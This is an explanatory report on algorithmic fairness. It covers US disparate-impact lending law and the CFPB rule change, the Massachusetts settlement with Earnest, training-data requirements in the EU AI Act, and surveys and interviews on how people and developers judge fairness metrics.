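Supporters of disparate impact reply that Congress expected courts to consider effects when it wrote the credit law, and that regulators had recognised such claims since the 1970s. They also say that a gap in outcomes alone is not illegal, because a lender can defend a practice that serves a real business need. They therefore see the law as requiring better models rather than equal outcomes.

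In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, Illinois and New York, made a similar case in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They added that looking at effects can expose deliberate discrimination that is well hidden. They also argued that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite a law that Congress passed.

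This last point matters for credit because the CFPB changed a regulation, not the Act behind it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so courts must now decide for themselves what the Act means. That could help either side, since judges don't have to defer to the CFPB's old reading or its new one.

Machine learning makes it matter more whether the law prohibits only deliberate discrimination. A model has no motive, and its developers may not know that a combination of features works as a proxy for race. If only deliberate discrimination is illegal, an applicant can do little about such a model, even if the lender could easily have replaced it. But machine learning also increases the worry about racial balancing, because software can hit a numerical target very precisely by sacrificing everything the target leaves out.

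On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB over its rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the organisations representing the plaintiffs, lists three changes they want the court to stop, including the end of disparate-impact liability.

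The bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, which had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and marketing out of Black neighbourhoods. This change also matters for advertising algorithms, because people cannot apply for a loan they never hear about. The remaining change restricts special purpose credit programmes, which lenders set up for groups that have had trouble getting credit. These programmes are one of the few ways a lender can openly offer different terms to a disadvantaged group, so restricting them limits a legal alternative to separate thresholds.

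### Massachusetts and Earnest

The states' guidance creates no new duties, but an earlier case shows how a state can use existing laws. In July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The state alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact and that its underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

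One of the features in question was the average default rate at the applicant's college. This rate can help predict repayment, but using it means judging applicants by what other students did. Applicants who went to colleges with poorer students, many of them Black or Hispanic, do worse as a result. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and to how Earnest had trained a model on its employees' past decisions. If those employees had been inconsistent or prejudiced, the model would have learned to copy them, a problem called label bias.

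Under the settlement, Earnest had to test its models for unfair gaps, keep records of how they work and report to the state. Massachusetts did not impose a particular fairness metric or require equal approval rates. That fits the defenders' account of disparate impact, in which a gap is a reason to investigate. The settlement sets out what the state alleged and what the lender agreed to do, but it does not show whether later applicants fared better. Measuring that would require approval and repayment figures from before and after the changes, and ideally from a similar lender that didn't make them.

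A national lender now faces federal regulators who will not pursue disparate impact and a group of states that say they will. Ending its tests for disparate impact would save the lender little money and leave it unprepared for a state investigation. Continuing them also carries some risk, because records showing that the lender knew about gaps and did nothing could be used as evidence against it.

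### Representative data in the EU AI Act

European law regulates training data much more directly. The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, or help recruit workers, for example by targeting job adverts. Article 10 requires the data for training and testing such a system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people and places the system is meant for. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent and reduce them.

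A representative dataset is not necessarily balanced. If a minority makes up 2% of a country, a representative sample of 10,000 borrowers contains about 200 of its members, which may be too few for a model to learn from. The Act requires data to be "sufficiently" representative and separately requires developers to deal with bias, so such a sample is probably not enough on its own, but the Act does not specify how many records are needed. It also does not prescribe a fairness metric or set a maximum gap between groups, so a bank that equalises true positive rates and one that calibrates its scores within groups could both claim to comply.

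Gaps between groups are hard to measure without knowing who belongs to which group, but EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion or health. Article 10 of the Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other companies, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

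This gives European developers a legal permission to use sensitive data that American developers often lack. Regulation B generally stops US lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so they have to estimate it, as Meta does. But a European bank that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity would still have to ask them, and those who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse.

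These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for systems on the high-risk list, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI that forms part of products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028. Nobody can yet judge from experience whether a legal duty to use representative data makes products fairer.

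Many consumer products will never fall under Article 10. The high-risk list does not include ordinary voice assistants, chatbots, or face recognition that only confirms people are who they claim to be, as when unlocking a phone. Yet better training data can help most with face and voice recognition. The Act does cover lenders, but their problem is often thin credit files, which more records of the same kind would not solve.

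European lenders can face discrimination claims even before the AI Act applies. EU equality law already prohibits indirect racial discrimination in the supply of goods and services. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. This prohibition is close to the disparate-impact rule that US federal agencies have stopped enforcing.

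## Surveys and interviews with users, the public and developers

Neither US nor EU law sets a general rule for which fairness metric companies must use. One suggestion is to ask the public, but survey results conflict. Demographic parity matched most people's judgements in one survey, while none of the 26 participants in a later study chose it. Part of this difference probably comes from how researchers asked the question. Interviews with users and developers show more clearly how errors harm people and why companies often fail to measure them.

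### Two surveys with different winners

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 200 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Half judged algorithms that predict reoffending, and half judged algorithms that predict skin cancer. Each person saw up to 20 pairs, each made up of two algorithms with the same overall accuracy, and was asked, "Which of the two algorithms is more discriminatory?" They were shown both algorithms' predictions for ten invented people, along with those people's true outcomes, race and sex. A program picked each new pair to narrow down which of four metrics best explained the person's answers so far.

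Demographic parity matched 80% of people in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. No other metric matched more than 4%, and the remaining people did not clearly match any metric.

These figures may overstate support for demographic parity. It is the only one of the four metrics that people can judge without comparing the predictions with the true outcomes, so people in a hurry would tend to follow it. When the researchers displayed the calculated metrics, the answers of 17 of 20 people still matched demographic parity in the crime scenario, but only 9 of 20 did in the cancer scenario. When they replaced demographic parity with two other metrics, about half the participants' answers did not clearly match any metric.

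People also gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were higher, as when an algorithm would predict skin cancer rather than the severity of flu. Srivastava and colleagues offered them a choice of three algorithms. One was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, another was right for 92% and 90%, and the third levelled down to 86% for both.

In *Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), Harrison, Hanson and colleagues asked 502 workers on the same website to compare two models for granting bail. Each model treated Black and white defendants equally on one measure and unequally on another. For example, one model wrongly denied bail to 35% of the defendants in each group who would have returned for trial, but it was 79% accurate overall for one group and 53% for the other. The other model was 61% accurate for both groups but wrongly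 denied bail to 45% of such defendants in one group and 24% in the other.

Participants preferred equal rates of wrongful bail denial to equal accuracy, by 57% to 18% when the inequality hurt Black defendants and by 54% to 15% when it hurt white defendants. They also preferred equal rates of wrongful denial to equal chances of getting bail, a form of demographic parity, by 47% to 16%, but only when white defendants were the disadvantaged group.

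Demographic parity therefore came out ahead in one survey but behind in part of the other. Participants in one survey judged whether algorithms were discriminatory, while those in the other chose which one to use. Srivastava and colleagues showed individual people, while Harrison and colleagues drew bar charts of the rates, which made wrongful denials easy to see. In an online study of 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, found that the type of chart significantly changed how fair people thought a model was.

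Participants in the bail survey also distinguished equality from fairness. One called a model unbiased because it wrongly denied bail to 35% of each group, but thought 35% was a high error rate. A company that reported only the difference in error rates between groups would not address that concern.

### Dividing a $50,000 loan

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) described a loan officer with $50,000 to lend and two applicants who each wanted all of it. Participants rated the fairness of three decisions on a scale from 1 to 9: give everything to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, split the money equally, or divide it in proportion to the repayment rates. With repayment rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional shares are about $31,800 and $18,200.

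The first survey had 200 participants and did not mention race. They rated the proportional split as fairer than the equal split for all four pairs of repayment rates. They also rated it as fairer than giving everything to the stronger applicant, except when the repayment rates were very far apart.

A second survey, of 1,800 people, included the applicants' races. Participants again rated the proportional split fairest overall. When the repayment rates were very far apart, they rated giving all the money to the stronger applicant as fairer than an equal split, but only if the stronger applicant was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

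Participants may not have considered that the proportional split has a lower expected return. If a repayment rate of 70% means a 70% chance of repaying in full, the officer can expect to get back about $29,500 from the proportional split and $35,000 from lending everything to the stronger applicant. The survey also asked about dividing money between two individuals, whereas lenders usually have to approve or refuse each application. It therefore provides little evidence on whether a lender should equalize error rates across groups.

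### Newer surveys

Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested whether the cause of a gap matters to people. They told participants how accurately a model predicted cancer when its developers trained it on one race alone, and how much training data each race had. Participants then rated the fairness of three models trained on both races. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for race A and 78% for race B, and these were the options:

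| Model trained on both races | Accuracy for race A | Accuracy for race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Gap kept | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred equal accuracy. When the separate models differed by ten points, the model that kept that gap got the highest average rating, although its lead over the first option was statistically weak. This is strange because the first option serves race B better and race A no worse. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' results as a baseline.

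The lead was no longer distinguishable from noise when the better-served race also had 3 or 20 times as much training data. People may be less willing to accept a gap if they think more data could close it. However, the sample was small and unusual. The 85 respondents, who answered between November 2023 and January 2024, were mostly young people with technical training.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) spent nearly two hours with each of 30 people who had no AI training. The participants examined a credit model and decided which features it should not discriminate on, which fairness metric to apply to each and how large a gap to allow. Four cared mainly about which facts went into the model, so the researchers analysed the answers of the 26 who judged it by its results.

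Those 26 people made 128 choices of metric. They chose counterfactual fairness 31 times, a definition of their own 28 times and equal opportunity 20 times, and never chose demographic parity. Twenty of them used different metrics for different features. They also worried about features that discrimination law doesn't cover. Fifteen wanted to check whether the model treated people differently depending on whether they had given a telephone number, which one participant called "just nonsense".

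The participants set strict limits. Those who chose equalized odds would accept an average gap of only 3.2% for foreign workers, compared with the 10% that developers commonly allow. But they were not told how a stricter limit would affect the number of defaults or refused loans. The test data also covered only 200 applicants, so in a small group one person could change a rate by more than three percentage points.

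The participants had also read about each metric's strengths and weaknesses, unlike those who had only compared pairs of algorithms. This may help explain why demographic parity did so badly, but 26 people recruited locally cannot show what the public prefers.

Preferences also vary with the decision at stake. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) asked people to choose between fairness and privacy, where the privacy risk was that an outsider could work out the make-up of the training data. Most people favoured fairness in the prison (73%) and job (67%) scenarios, but privacy in the mortgage (57%) and insurance (56%) scenarios.

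### Whether people understand the metrics

In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), Saha, Schumann and colleagues tested how well 349 people understood fairness rules for hiring. Each person was tested on one of four rules, which was explained with pictures. For example, they were asked whether the rule always let a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. Demographic parity does not, because the most qualified applicants may come disproportionately from one group.

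The average score was 53%. Most of the original questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored close to 50%. People who were confident they understood a rule scored no better than those who were not. A university degree raised the expected score by 14 percentage points compared with not finishing high school.

Participants found the rule requiring equal false negative rates the hardest to understand. This rule is equal opportunity described in terms of the qualified applicants who get no offer, and several participants could not see why an employer would turn away qualified people. Describing it in terms of the qualified applicants who get offers might have been clearer, but the researchers did not test this.

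People who understood a rule better tended to like it slightly less. The relationship was weak, but it had also appeared in an earlier survey of 147 people about demographic parity. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 out of 9 on the comprehension test, while those who agreed with it averaged 5.5. Some survey support for a metric may therefore come from people who misunderstand it.

Some people find fairness metrics hard to understand even with more time and help. In the credit study, nine of the 26 participants said that understanding the metrics took considerable effort, although a researcher was in the room to answer questions.

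### Changing one's voice to be understood

Users can describe how a product fails them without understanding fairness metrics. In 2021, Mengesha and colleagues published a study of African Americans' experiences with speech recognition. According to Mojarad and Tang's summary, errors made people feel "othered" and think the technology was not made for them, and they changed how they spoke to be understood.

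When users change how they speak or give up on a product, the company may not see the problem. Suppose a woman asks her phone for directions, gets the wrong street and repeats the request in a more mainstream accent. If the phone then gets it right and she keeps speaking to it that way, the company's records will show few errors. If she stops using the product, her requests will no longer appear in the records. The gap between groups of speakers can therefore look smaller in error rates from everyday use than in tests on ordinary conversation.

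The feeling that the technology was made for other people has some basis in the training data. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open collections used to train language models. Common quality filters also remove it more often than they remove mainstream American English.

Few researchers have studied these experiences. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) found 44 relevant papers on speech recognition and related technology. Of these, 31 came from machine learning and language processing, and only 11 from human-computer interaction, the field that usually studies users. Cunningham and colleagues warn that errors can also have serious consequences in policing and surveillance, where the speaker may not have chosen to use the system.

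### What developers say they do

In 2019 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues published interviews with 35 people who worked on commercial machine learning products and a survey of 267 practitioners. Many teams looked first to their training data when they wanted to make a product fairer, whereas researchers had concentrated on changing the algorithms. Harrison and colleagues note that teams could also lack the demographic data needed for a fairness analysis.

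In 2022, Michael Madaio and colleagues reported on interviews and workshops with 33 AI practitioners at three technology companies. The practitioners had trouble choosing performance metrics, deciding which groups to compare and collecting suitable data. Business pressure also led teams to put customers ahead of marginalised groups.

Both studies predate the release of ChatGPT, so they cannot show how teams test today's chatbots. In a more recent literature review, Luo and colleagues report that AI experts tend to choose metrics that are popular and easy to implement, and sometimes reuse one from an earlier evaluation or from their organisation's standard set. These experts often apply the same metric to every protected attribute. Nearly half of the published studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single metric, though academic studies may not reflect what product teams do.

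A fairness metric can be easy to implement but hard to pass. Accurate models often fail demographic parity, for example, although it is simple to calculate. Interviews are a poor way to find out whether teams choose metrics that their products already pass, since few developers would volunteer this. A researcher would need to see the results that teams calculated but did not report.

### Whether a majority can settle the choice

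Supporters of asking the public argue that technical expertise gives developers no special authority over what is fair. Srivastava and colleagues argue that because predictions affect people's lives, the most appropriate metric is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given setting. Tong and colleagues add that the public may lose trust in a system if its fairness rules seem unfair. Consulting people can also reveal problems that experts miss, such as a credit model's reliance on telephone numbers.

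Surveys measure what people think is fair, and people may be wrong. Harrison and colleagues advise developers against crowdsourcing the decision, because only a bare majority of participants supported even their clearest result. In eight of their survey's 12 versions, participants also significantly preferred a human judge to either model, which a survey offering only a choice of models would have missed.

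A majority can also outvote the people who suffer most from the errors. About three quarters of the participants in the bail survey were white, and one preferred the model that was more accurate for white defendants because "I am a white American". Few participants gave reasons like this, but others may have been self-interested without saying so. Luo and colleagues did not tell participants how the model would rate them, because people tend to consider a system fairer when it favours them. *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that political views and personal experience also affect these judgements, so survey results depend partly on who is asked.

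The same person may reasonably want different rules for jail and insurance decisions, because wrongly jailing someone is worse than overcharging them. But seeing the same figures in a new chart is not a good reason to change an answer. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) distinguishes judgements based on careful thought about the information from those based on superficial cues. The two are hard to tell apart in a short survey.

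The hypothetical lender could probably get whichever answer it wanted by choosing how to ask. Most respondents would probably agree that people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in both groups, and the lender's original decisions meet that standard. But many would object to those same decisions if told that the lender had approved 560 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 380 of 1,000 from group B.

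A lender that wanted honest advice would give respondents both facts, explain who would lose under each alternative and include enough members of group B. It would also let respondents reject the model altogether. Harrison and colleagues propose that developers publish their design decisions so that experts and the public can debate whether to use the model.
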